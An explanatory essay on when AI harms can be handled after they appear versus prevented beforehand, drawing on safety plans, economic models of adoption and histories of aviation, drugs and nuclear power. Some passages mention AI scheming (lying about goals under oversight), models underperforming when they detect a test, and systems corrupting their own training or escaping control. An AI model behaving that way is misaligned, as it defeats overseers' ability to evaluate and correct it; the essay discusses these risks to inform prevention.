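# Which AI harms can be handled after they appear and which must be prevented before the first case

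## The question and the terms it needs

People who build, sell or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) can deal with its potential harms in two broad ways. Detect-and-respond means letting an activity go ahead, watching for harm, then containing and repairing what occurs. Prevention before first occurrence means putting safeguards in place, or holding back altogether, before any case of the harm has happened. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from the developer Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call detect-and-respond "observe and mitigate". They think it is right for most risks of a new technology but plainly insufficient for incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity.

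Two cases mark the ends of the range. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company restored the earlier version about five days after the rollout began. The other case is an engineered pandemic. If an AI model had helped someone make the pathogen, switching off the model would not stop the disease from spreading. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts a deliberately designed pandemic in the same class.

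Most AI risks lie between these two, and erring in either direction causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Shah and colleagues illustrate the harm of premature rules with airline deregulation, which brought economic gains and no loss of safety. The example supports their point less than it appears to, because the American deregulation of 1978 lifted controls on fares and routes but kept the safety rules.

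### From the start of a harm to its repair

An example from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) can be used to follow a response step by step. A criminal generates spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients) with a general-purpose AI model and uses them to break into an arms manufacturer's computers. The criminal then copies sensitive files and sells them to a foreign state.

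The harm starts when an employee falls for the phishing message. Someone then has to notice, and this step can easily fail because the intruder hides or, with other harms, because each victim loses too little to complain. Next, investigators have to trace the break-in to its cause. AI makes this harder because its role in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than tobacco's role in disease, according to Bernardi and colleagues. If the criminal ran the model on a private machine, no company has a log of what the model wrote.

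Someone with the authority to act then has to decide to do so. That person may doubt the evidence or fear the cost, and the authority is often split between agencies or countries. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely known. Containment means closing the criminal's account and locking the intruder out of the network, and it fails if the criminal opens another account. In the last step, repair, the manufacturer can rebuild its network but cannot take back the files.

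Response time is the time from the start of a harm to its containment, and it matters most for harms that grow. If a harm doubles every three days, it will reach about a thousand times its original size when the response takes thirty days, but only about thirty times when the response takes fifteen.

A fast response does not help when the first event does all the damage. The scale of a single failure, meaning the most harm that one event could do before anyone can stop it, therefore has to be considered separately. Shah and colleagues recall that scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis because a test could itself have caused the disaster.

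### What "reversible" can mean

Reversibility has three senses, and a harm can be reversible in one but not another. The most obvious sense is that the damage can be undone, which is true of stolen money that a bank can refund but not of a death.

Whether the cause of the damage can be stopped is a separate question. OpenAI could withdraw its update for every user with one decision because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls. No single decision can withdraw a pathogen or a computer program that copies itself from machine to machine.

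A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without asking its maker. Some developers publish them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) says that the risks then spread "irreversibly once weights are released", because nobody can recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. Someone leaked Meta's Llama model online a week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. The paper also reports that models with published weights trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If that pattern holds, an ability that first appears in a closed model, which its maker can switch off, will appear within about a year in a model that nobody can switch off.

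A harm can be irreversible for its victim and still be one that society may risk. Fatal road accidents are an example. Shah and colleagues do not count a self-driving car crash as a severe harm, because fatal crashes already happen regularly with human drivers. A single crash kills a few people at most and leaves the rest of the traffic running, investigators can learn from it, and many people benefit from being able to drive.

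Grey and Segerie apply similar reasoning to much larger harms. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Learning from failure is impossible in the existential case. The 1918 influenza counts as recoverable by their test because civilisation recovered, although the deaths were permanent.

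Somebody therefore has to judge whose losses count, how many deaths a benefit can justify, and whether it matters that the people at risk never agreed to the risk or stand to gain nothing from it. These are moral questions, so crash rates and death tolls can inform the answers but can't settle them. Shah and colleagues do not define exactly where severe harm begins, and hold that society should decide this, not Google DeepMind.

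### Thresholds and the tests behind them

When even one case of a harm is too many, developers must decide whether to add safeguards before the first case occurs. They mostly base this decision on what their models can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

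An if-then rule links the two. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) uses as its main example a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. If a developer has such a model, it may offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Several leading companies have adopted similar policies.

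It is hard to find out whether the "if" holds. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give untrained people the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Developers instead use multiple-choice questions on laboratory procedure, tasks the model does alone, open-ended questions whose answers an expert marks, or trials in which volunteers attempt harmless work of similar difficulty with and without the model's help. Because most of these tasks are easier than making and releasing a weapon, a poor score is fair evidence that the dangerous ability is absent, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it is present.

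A low score is reliable only if the testers drew out everything the model can do. Shah and colleagues cite work on a hacking benchmark in which researchers raised performance by up to twenty times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. A model that can distinguish a test from real use may also score below its real ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's capabilities "an imperfect proxy for risk" that appeals to regulators because capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk itself. The harm an ability causes also depends on who gets hold of the model and what defences they meet.

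### Three triggers on one timeline

A trigger is a rule for when somebody must act. The table places three kinds of trigger on one timeline, using advice on biological weapons as the example.

| Point on the timeline | What happens | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precursor ability | The model answers laboratory questions well but could not guide a novice | Early-warning trigger |
| Full capability | An evaluation finds that the model could guide a novice to a weapon | First-appearance trigger |
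| First misuse | Someone makes an attempt with the model's help, and it fails or the police stop it | Incident trigger, after a near miss |
| Large harm | Someone releases the pathogen and it spreads | Incident trigger, after the damage |

An incident trigger calls for action after a real-world harm or near miss. Of the three triggers, it rests on the firmest evidence and causes the fewest false alarms. It works well if the first misuse is a warning shot, a limited incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. But the first misuse may be large, or it may go unnoticed.

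A first-appearance trigger requires action once an evaluation finds that a model has the dangerous capability. That action precedes any misuse if the developer tests before release and can delay release while it builds the safeguards. It comes too late if the safeguards take longer to build than the developer is willing to wait, or if a rival releases a similar model first. Thieves may also steal the weights during the delay, and the harm may begin inside the company, because developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

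An early-warning trigger calls for action before models reach the dangerous capability. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes this as leaving a "buffer", which developers usually measure in months or in the amount of computing used for training. Google DeepMind, for example, has planned "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may be getting close to the capability.

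It is hard to know what to look for before a dangerous ability appears. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each such ability down into the simpler skills it requires. They use the example of a thief, who must be able to pick locks to empty a vault. Picking locks takes practice with tools and good hand-eye coordination, and before any of that the thief must be able to see or feel the vault. They break down scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, in the same way. The system must first be able to reason about itself, then to reason about the people overseeing it, and then to lie about its goals even under strong oversight.

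An early trigger causes false alarms. Surgeons need hand-eye coordination as much as burglars do, so a rule triggered by that skill would stop both. A rule triggered by lock-picking would stop fewer innocent people but leave less time before the burglary. Every early-warning trigger involves this trade-off, and how early to set it depends on how long the safeguards take to prepare.

### Responses that leave the model alone

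All three triggers may lead a developer or a government to restrict a model, but restriction is becoming harder as training gets cheaper. One estimate put the computing cost of training GPT-3, an early large language model, at at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also affect harmless users, such as virology students. Bernardi and colleagues therefore argue for adaptation as well as restriction. Adaptation means changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from an AI ability people already have. They sort these changes by where each one interrupts the path from use to a first harm to its wider consequences.

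Avoiding a harmful use means making it harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the threat of prison might deter the criminal. Defending means assuming that the messages will arrive and making them fail, for instance by training staff to recognise them and letting very few people open the sensitive files. Remedying means limiting the loss once the intruder is in. The firm could have kept false documents among the real ones so that the foreign buyer would not know which to trust. The same three categories apply to a forged video in an election campaign. A state can criminalise the interference, platforms can label the fake, and in an extreme case the authorities can hold the vote again.

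Some of this is possible even for biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for screening commercial orders of synthetic DNA, which is what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Screening could keep an attacker from getting the necessary material, regardless of what a model had explained.

Remedy differs from detect-and-respond in that much of it has to happen in advance. Remedies for an attack on the power grid include backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the network. A hospital can use a generator only if it bought one before the attack. For fast harms, then, even a policy of responding afterwards requires money and work before the first case.

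The scheme fits some risks better than others. Bernardi and colleagues consider a world in which AI systems make high-stakes decisions without effective human oversight. They suggest that government agencies could respond by stripping harmful systems of their roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. This assumes that the agencies would still have the power to do so, which a serious loss of control would put in doubt. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some risks could do permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly.

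## Theory: when it is reasonable to learn from the first failure

Detect-and-respond works only if people survive the first failure and can do better the next time. With most hazards, they do. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gives the examples of car accidents, poisonous foods, volcanic eruptions and influenza epidemics. These have happened many times, so societies could learn by trial and error how to live with them. He is concerned with disasters that leave nobody to learn from them.

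### Disasters without survivors

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly they affect each one. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm, such as a fatal accident or a genocide, kills its targets or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both terminal and global. For such risks Bostrom calls the reactive approach ("see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience") unworkable, because there would be no later chance to apply the lesson. Societies would need foresight and a willingness to accept the moral and economic costs of acting before anything had gone wrong.

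The argument depends on how many people a failure harms as well as how severely. Trial and error is strictly impossible only when the harm reaches everybody. If a disaster kills many people but spares others, the survivors can still learn from it, as operators of other chemical plants could after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. The question is then whether anyone may accept such deaths as a way to learn.

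Bostrom also expects societies to prepare badly for such a disaster. They have never witnessed one, so their fear is probably out of proportion to the danger. Protection is also a global public good, so a country that pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit and is tempted to leave the expense to others. Smaller events of the same kind can sometimes provide evidence about the risk. For example, small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. Most of the serious risks on Bostrom's list have no such precedent.

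Terminal harms can happen slowly. Bostrom includes among them what he calls "whimpers", in which a civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses the things people value. People would have plenty of time to respond to a whimper, but they could still fail to recognise the loss until it was permanent.

The weak point of the proactive approach is that it depends on foresight. In 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, and put the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanorobots first, ahead of badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens. Nobody has built such nanorobots since, and AI developers' safety plans now focus on AI and engineered pathogens. His argument therefore establishes that trial and error cannot manage a terminal, global risk, but it does not establish which technologies carry one. The claim that people would have only one try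 at building a safe superintelligence applies the same reasoning, but whether superintelligence carries such a risk is disputed. Bostrom's own standard for ruling out a risk is demanding. He counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because nobody could yet be sure that it would not ignite the atmosphere, although this was physically impossible.

### Correction during use

The other extreme is a system whose individual decisions hardly matter. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, call a setting "low-stakes" if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. People in such a setting care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A spam filter comes close, because one misplaced email rarely matters, users mark the mistakes,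 and the next version makes fewer of them.

The formal definition needs three quantities. The system makes T decisions, one after another. Suppose that it errs in a single decision and then behaves exactly as intended for ever after. The largest difference that this one decision could make to how well things turn out is ρ. The delay k is the number of decisions that pass before developers can train the system on what it has just done. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, to stay within a constant multiple of

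ρ × k × √T.

The square root matters because it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, and we ignore the constant, the limit on the shortfall is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The system still makes mistakes, but they become a smaller share of its decisions.

In this setting, developers do not have to foresee the difficult cases. When the world changes, the system may perform badly until retraining on the new cases corrects it. The damage in the meantime depends on ρ times k, roughly the scale of a single failure multiplied by the response time. If one decision could ruin everything, the formula allows a shortfall larger than everything at stake, so staying within that limit offers no protection.

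Correction works only if the people giving feedback can tell a bad decision from a good one, and if the AI system cannot corrupt its own training, or take control of resources, faster than developers can retrain it. The standard proof of such a limit covers only convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the same lowest point, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. It is reasonable to expect the limit to hold for neural networks too, but no one has proved this in general.

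Researchers who use the concept of low stakes acknowledge that individually low-stakes decisions can still add up to serious harm. In a country with so many legal and bureaucratic safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days of small steps, no single decision by an AI system could do much damage. But if officials cannot understand what the steps add up to, they may approve every step toward a disaster. Retraining would not help, because nobody would have marked any step as a mistake. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI systems, would be a harm of this kind.

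### The case for allowing errors

Preventing errors can also harm people. In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argues that taking risks makes life safer. He opposes a rule he calls "trial without error", under which nobody may introduce a technology until someone has solved the problems it will cause. People often learn what a thing does by using it, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to forbid almost everything, and existing hazards would continue to kill people. For example, a regulator who rejects a new drug for fear of an unknown side effect leaves patients with their disease. People who seldom face small failures also get little practice in coping with large ones.

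Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms, but he holds that such anticipation is usually worse than resilience, by which he means learning from error how to recover in better shape.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that each of 100 new technologies saves 10,000 lives over its history and that early mistakes with each kill 500 people. Allowing the trials saves a net 950,000 lives, so banning them would be a terrible mistake. Now suppose that one of the hundred kills 100 million people. It would take about 10,000 more successful technologies to save as many lives as that one took. Wildavsky describes trial and error as accepting small dangers to avoid or lessen big ones, which doesn't work when the trial itself poses the big danger.

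His best answer is that anyone can say the next trial might be the ruinous one. He criticised the argument that no dose of a chemical is safe on these grounds, since it would let the smallest conceivable chance of disaster block any new substance. This is a fair objection when the only argument against a trial is that disaster is possible. Someone who wants to forbid a trial should at least be able to explain how the harm would grow faster than people could respond to it. That is easy to explain for a contagious pathogen, but harder for a toxic food additive, which harms the people who eat it and can be recalled to end the exposure.

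People can also make a trial small enough that its errors do little harm, although something dangerous, such as knowledge, may still get out. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers, while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice for pest control, produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The experiment killed only laboratory mice, but it led scientists to suspect that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The researchers quickly published the work, and nobody can withdraw that knowledge.

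### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied a simpler form of this dispute, in which a decision-maker can act now or wait and learn more. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average and then compares the totals will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is neutral towards risk. This method leaves out the chance to learn more before choosing, which the planner loses once the forests are cut down.

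Arrow and Fisher reached the same conclusion in the same year, in work on the development of wilderness. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarises the two papers as showing that it is best to delay an irreversible investment when its benefits are uncertain and it may be possible to learn more about them, even if waiting has a cost. This is called the irreversibility effect.

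For example, a technology might yield 10 in each of two periods but have a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful and still in use in the second period, it does damage of 80, so the average damage from keeping it in use is 16. The table gives the average result of adopting now and of waiting one period.

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo adoption, and time alone reveals the harm | 10 + 10 − 16 = 4 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
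| People can stop in time, and time alone reveals the harm | 10 + 8 = 18 | 8 |
| Nobody can undo adoption, and only use reveals the harm | 4 | 0 |

In the first row, a society that waits gives up the first 10 and then adopts only if the technology has proved safe, which happens 80% of the time. Waiting is worth twice as much as adopting. In the second row, a society that adopts gets 10 at once and has an 80% chance of another 10, because if the technology turns out to be harmful, the society abandons it before the damage occurs. In the third row, a society learns nothing by waiting. Adopting in the second period would yield 10 − 16 = −6 on average, so a society that has waited does best never to adopt, and ends with 0.

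The quasi-option value of waiting is the extra value it has because people may learn something. In the first row it is 8, since waiting without learning would be worth 0. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, makes the same qualification as the third row, that delay can improve a decision only if further information can resolve the ignorance.

Adopting a technology can be the better choice even if its harm would be irreversible. If the chance of harm in the first row were 10%, adopting would be worth 12 and waiting 9, and the two are equal at a chance of one in seven. The size of the harm matters more than irreversibility, because it determines how reliably people must be able to stop the technology. Suppose the chance of harm is again 20%, the harm becomes apparent over time, and people sometimes stop a harmful technology in time. For adopting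 now to beat waiting, they must succeed in at least 29% of the bad cases if the damage is 80, and in at least 99.4% if it is 8,000.

The choice in the example is all-or-nothing, but real adoption comes in degrees. Narain and colleagues define the effect for that case too. Their reference point is the initial choice that leaves the most freedom later, such as no adoption if adoption can only grow. The effect holds if a person who expects to learn more chooses at least as close to that point as a person who expects to learn less.

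Economists have disputed how general the irreversibility effect is. In 1980 Epstein analysed a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning it. The prospect of learning the price may lead the firm to buy more machines or fewer, depending partly on how easily workers can replace them. Epstein took this as a case where the effect fails. Narain and colleagues reply that he defined flexibility too narrowly, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance.

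### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Whether to wait depends, then, on what waiting can teach. Two economic models of AI adoption differ mainly on this point.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. For instance, secondary schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that pupils learned less with them. The more capable the technology is by then, the more harm its misuse does.

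In this model, each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the chance that one is coming, however little they use the technology. A sector should switch to the technology when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that disaster strikes this year, times the chance that the sector will then be unable to switch back, times everything it would lose from then on.

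The best course is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, add others slowly, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces. The estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

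If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. Rapid growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little of it. This holds only when the potential damage exceeds what the technology produces. In sectors with smaller potential damage, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

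Private firms would adopt a new technology too early, since they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms that carry it, so a sector that should adopt the technology last might do so first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that separate taxes for each sector could correct this. If regulators cannot set such taxes, they can let the less dangerous sectors decide when to adopt the technology and bar the rest from using it until a fixed date.

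These results concern large but limited damage. No sector in the illustration loses more than five times its output, and the decision-makers always survive. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution, and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. They also leave for later work the possibility that people learn about the danger from early use.

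*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) starts from that possibility. Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people are more likely to discover a harm the more widely they use the technology. In his two-period model, society chooses how widely to adopt the technology, then chooses again knowing whether any harm has appeared.

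Suppose that full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period, that the technology does damage of 40 per period if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 28%. The average result is −1.2 per period, so a society that cannot learn whether the technology is harmful should never adopt it. A society that can learn by using it and can withdraw should adopt it fully and immediately. It loses 1.2 on average in the first period but has a 72% chance of gaining 10 in the second, for an average total of 6. If it cannot withdraw, full adoption loses an average of 2.4 over the two periods. However, a rollout to about 43% of uses, extended to all of them if no harm appears, gains an average of 0.3. If the chance of harm is 30%, even the best limited rollout loses on average.

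The next table shows how, according to Gans, the ability to learn changes a society's adoption in the first period, compared with one that cannot learn.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower if they expect a net benefit; sometimes faster if they expect a net harm |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if they expect a net benefit; no change if they expect a net harm |

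The kind of harm largely determines which row applies. Lab learning suits products that behave the same way inside and outside the lab, and regulators already rely on it for drugs and building standards. It works less well when the harm depends on how people react. For example, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but still change behaviour once everybody uses it.

An AI system can be tried with a limited number of users after it leaves the laboratory and before full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and such a trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They reject a tax on harm as a substitute because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each developer expects.

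Gans also finds that when people learn by doing from a reversible technology, investing in ways to limit its harm weakens the case for adopting it rapidly, because there is less to gain from discovering a smaller harm early. For example, he suggests storing authentic historical records now with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that someone using AI to forge a record later could not give it a stamp from before 2024.

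The case for learning by doing weakens quickly as the damage grows. If the benefit stays at 10 and adoption is reversible, but the 28% chance of losing 40 becomes a 1% chance of losing 4,000, one period of full use loses about 30 on average. The knowledge it brings is worth at most 9.9, the expected benefit of using the technology safely in the second period. Gans's model always has a second period in which to use that knowledge, but if using the technology caused an engineered pandemic, the rest of the world would learn about the danger too late to avoid it.

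### When review and repair are not enough

A response might still work if someone could catch each dangerous action in time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies this for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending payments. A firm can have people review an agent's actions, or make the actions reversible and limit their reach. It can also make some kinds of action impossible, for instance by never giving the agent permission to send money to outside accounts.

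Nagaraj and Lee require the average loss in the worst 1% of the agent's sessions to stay below a limit that the firm has chosen. They then prove that, without prevention, no amount of review and reversal can bring this average below

L × p / 0.01,

where L is the smallest loss that an irreversible action causes and p is the chance of such an action in one session. If p is above 1%, the floor is L itself. In their example L is $50,000 and p about 0.59%. More than half of the worst 1% of sessions then contain an irreversible loss, and the average over them is at least $29,700. The firm's limit is $2,500. In their simulation the floor is about $148,000, because the typical irreversible loss is well above the minimum. The cheapest acceptable set of controls makes 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, although prevention costs more per unit than the other controls.

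The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because Nagaraj and Lee assume that neither review nor reversal can affect the irreversible action. They add a calculation that a designer can do before building anything, using only the size and frequency of the worst loss. They acknowledge that the result is "not a universal law" and that it weakens if reviewers can block some of the actions.

By a rough calculation from their figures, if reviewers stopped 90% of the irreversible transfers, the average in the worst sessions would still be about $14,800, almost six times the limit. To meet the limit, reviewers would have to stop more than 98%. The dollar amounts are illustrative, so the exact percentage should not be applied to a real system, but the requirement is steep, as it is in the two-period example.

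The timing of a check can matter more than its accuracy. A person who reads a log of completed transfers is too late to stop an irreversible one. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention if the agent cannot make the transfer itself and must pass it to a separate process with its own authorisation. Both arrangements put a human in charge of oversight, but only the second acts before the first loss.

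### Loss before response

For harms that come as separate cases at a steady rate, a simple product gives the damage done before anyone contains them:

loss before response = cases per day × loss per case × response time in days.

A fraud scheme might use AI-written messages to cheat 1,000 people a day of $1,000 each. If banks and police take ten days to shut it down, the victims lose $10 million. A hundred such schemes a year would cost $1 billion. An event that has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would do $100 billion of damage within an hour would also cost $1 billion a year on average.

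Although the average losses are equal, halving the response time saves fraud victims $500 million a year and saves nothing in the rare event, where the damage is complete before the response begins. Investigators also have a million fraud cases a year to study, but will most likely have no case of the rare event for decades. An insurer with enough capital might treat the two risks alike, but a country that could not recover from a $100 billion loss should not.

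The formula understates the danger when cases are not independent. Nagaraj and Lee compare a group of 256 agents that fail independently with a group whose members share an underlying model. Each independent agent needs a reserve of $153 against bad losses, while each agent in the shared-model group needs $782. The reserve is larger because one flaw can affect all the agents at once, turning many seemingly small failures into one large one.

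A small yearly risk also adds up. If the chance of a disaster is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To keep the 50-year risk down to 1%, a society would have to hold the yearly risk to about one in 5,000.

Fifty years without a disaster would not show that it had succeeded. The chance of such a record is 61% if the yearly risk is 1% and 95% if it is 0.1%, so the record is weak evidence for the lower figure. Learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model has the same problem. The estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to 2% after 50 years without one, but this assumes that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. If the average were 100 years, the estimate would still be 13%.

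## The historical record: how other technologies were made safe

Long before AI developers did, other industries had to choose between responding to accidents and preventing them. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) distinguishes three strategies: empirical, evolutionary and analytical. Which one an industry uses depends largely on how much harm a single accident can do.

The empirical strategy suits frequent, small accidents such as injuries at work. An employer counts the injuries and lost working days, changes a procedure, and sees whether the numbers fall. Aircraft crashes, hotel fires and train collisions are too rare for this approach, but each does enough damage to justify a thorough investigation. For these accidents, designers follow the evolutionary strategy, improving the system in response to the latest major accident.

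The analytical strategy is for accidents that are both very rare and unacceptable, such as a nuclear meltdown, where "design cannot be guided by empirical evidence from past accidents". Engineers predict how an accident could unfold and install several independent protective systems, so that it would occur only if all of them failed at once. Operators can still learn from experience by testing each pump and valve and counting its failures, even though they cannot test the whole accident.

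Rasmussen's chart of the three strategies shows that the accepted frequency of accidents is inversely proportional to the loss from each one. If one kind of accident is a hundred times worse than another, a mature society accepts it about a hundredth as often, so there are about a hundredth as many cases to learn from.

However severe the possible accident, the analytical strategy works only if the hazard is well defined and the system's structure determines the course of an accident, as a reactor's pipes and walls do. An AI agent with open access to the internet has no such fixed structure. Its failures could be too severe for people to learn from accidents and too poorly understood to predict reliably, and Rasmussen describes no strategy for that combination.

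### Aviation: learning from crashes

The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing 35 people. The British airline BOAC grounded its Comets, modified them, and resumed flights in March without knowing the cause. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators then submerged a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. In June the cabin split from metal fatigue, which proved to be the cause of the crashes. A redesigned Comet entered service in October 1958.

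Decades of such investigations, along with better engines, navigation and training, made flying far safer. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimates that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Aviation can learn this way because a crash usually kills a few hundred people at most and everyone notices it at once. Wreckage and flight recorders preserve the evidence, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of the type. But more people can die between the first crash and the grounding. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and killed 189 people, the American regulator estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked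 on new software. Regulators grounded the type worldwide only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 and killed 157 people.

Nobody can ground an AI model in this way once its weights are public.

### Medicines: testing before sale

The first child known to have been harmed by thalidomide, the daughter of an employee of the German company Grünenthal, was born without ears in December 1956. Nobody connected her condition to the drug, and Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in October 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea. In November 1961, almost five years after that first birth, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company that he suspected the drug of causing malformed limbs, and it withdrew the drug in Germany within two weeks. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

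The United States largely escaped the birth defects that thalidomide caused elsewhere. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused from September 1960 to approve the drug because its American distributor had not shown that it was safe. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she had to keep objecting. In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to obtain the agency's approval before selling it. Congress had passed the older requirement to show safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. It adopted both of these preventive rules after drugs had already harmed people.

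One company removed the cause of the harm by taking the drug off sale, but the children's injuries were permanent. Testing before sale works because researchers can give a drug to a few volunteers, then to more, and each dose endangers only the person who takes it or her unborn child. A trial reveals the harm itself on a small scale, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation reveals only an ability that could lead to harm.

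Trials also miss rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper limit, with 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of people). At that rate, a million users would include 1,000 people harmed, so monitoring has to continue after approval. Even common harms can persist for years. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and a trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking an older drug. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after it had caused an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

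### Nuclear power: analysis, then revision

In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT published the first full analysis of how American reactors might fail. The team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They also found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake at almost full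 power, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material. By that December, a little over two years after the Davis-Besse incident, the industry had founded an institute to share operating experience.

That accident was correctable because the last defence worked, but at Fukushima in 2011 the last defence failed. The owner had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 it calculated that one of more than 15 metres was possible, but it had not acted on that figure when a wave of about that height hit the plant three years later. The water disabled nearly all the emergency generators at once, three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, many of them for years.

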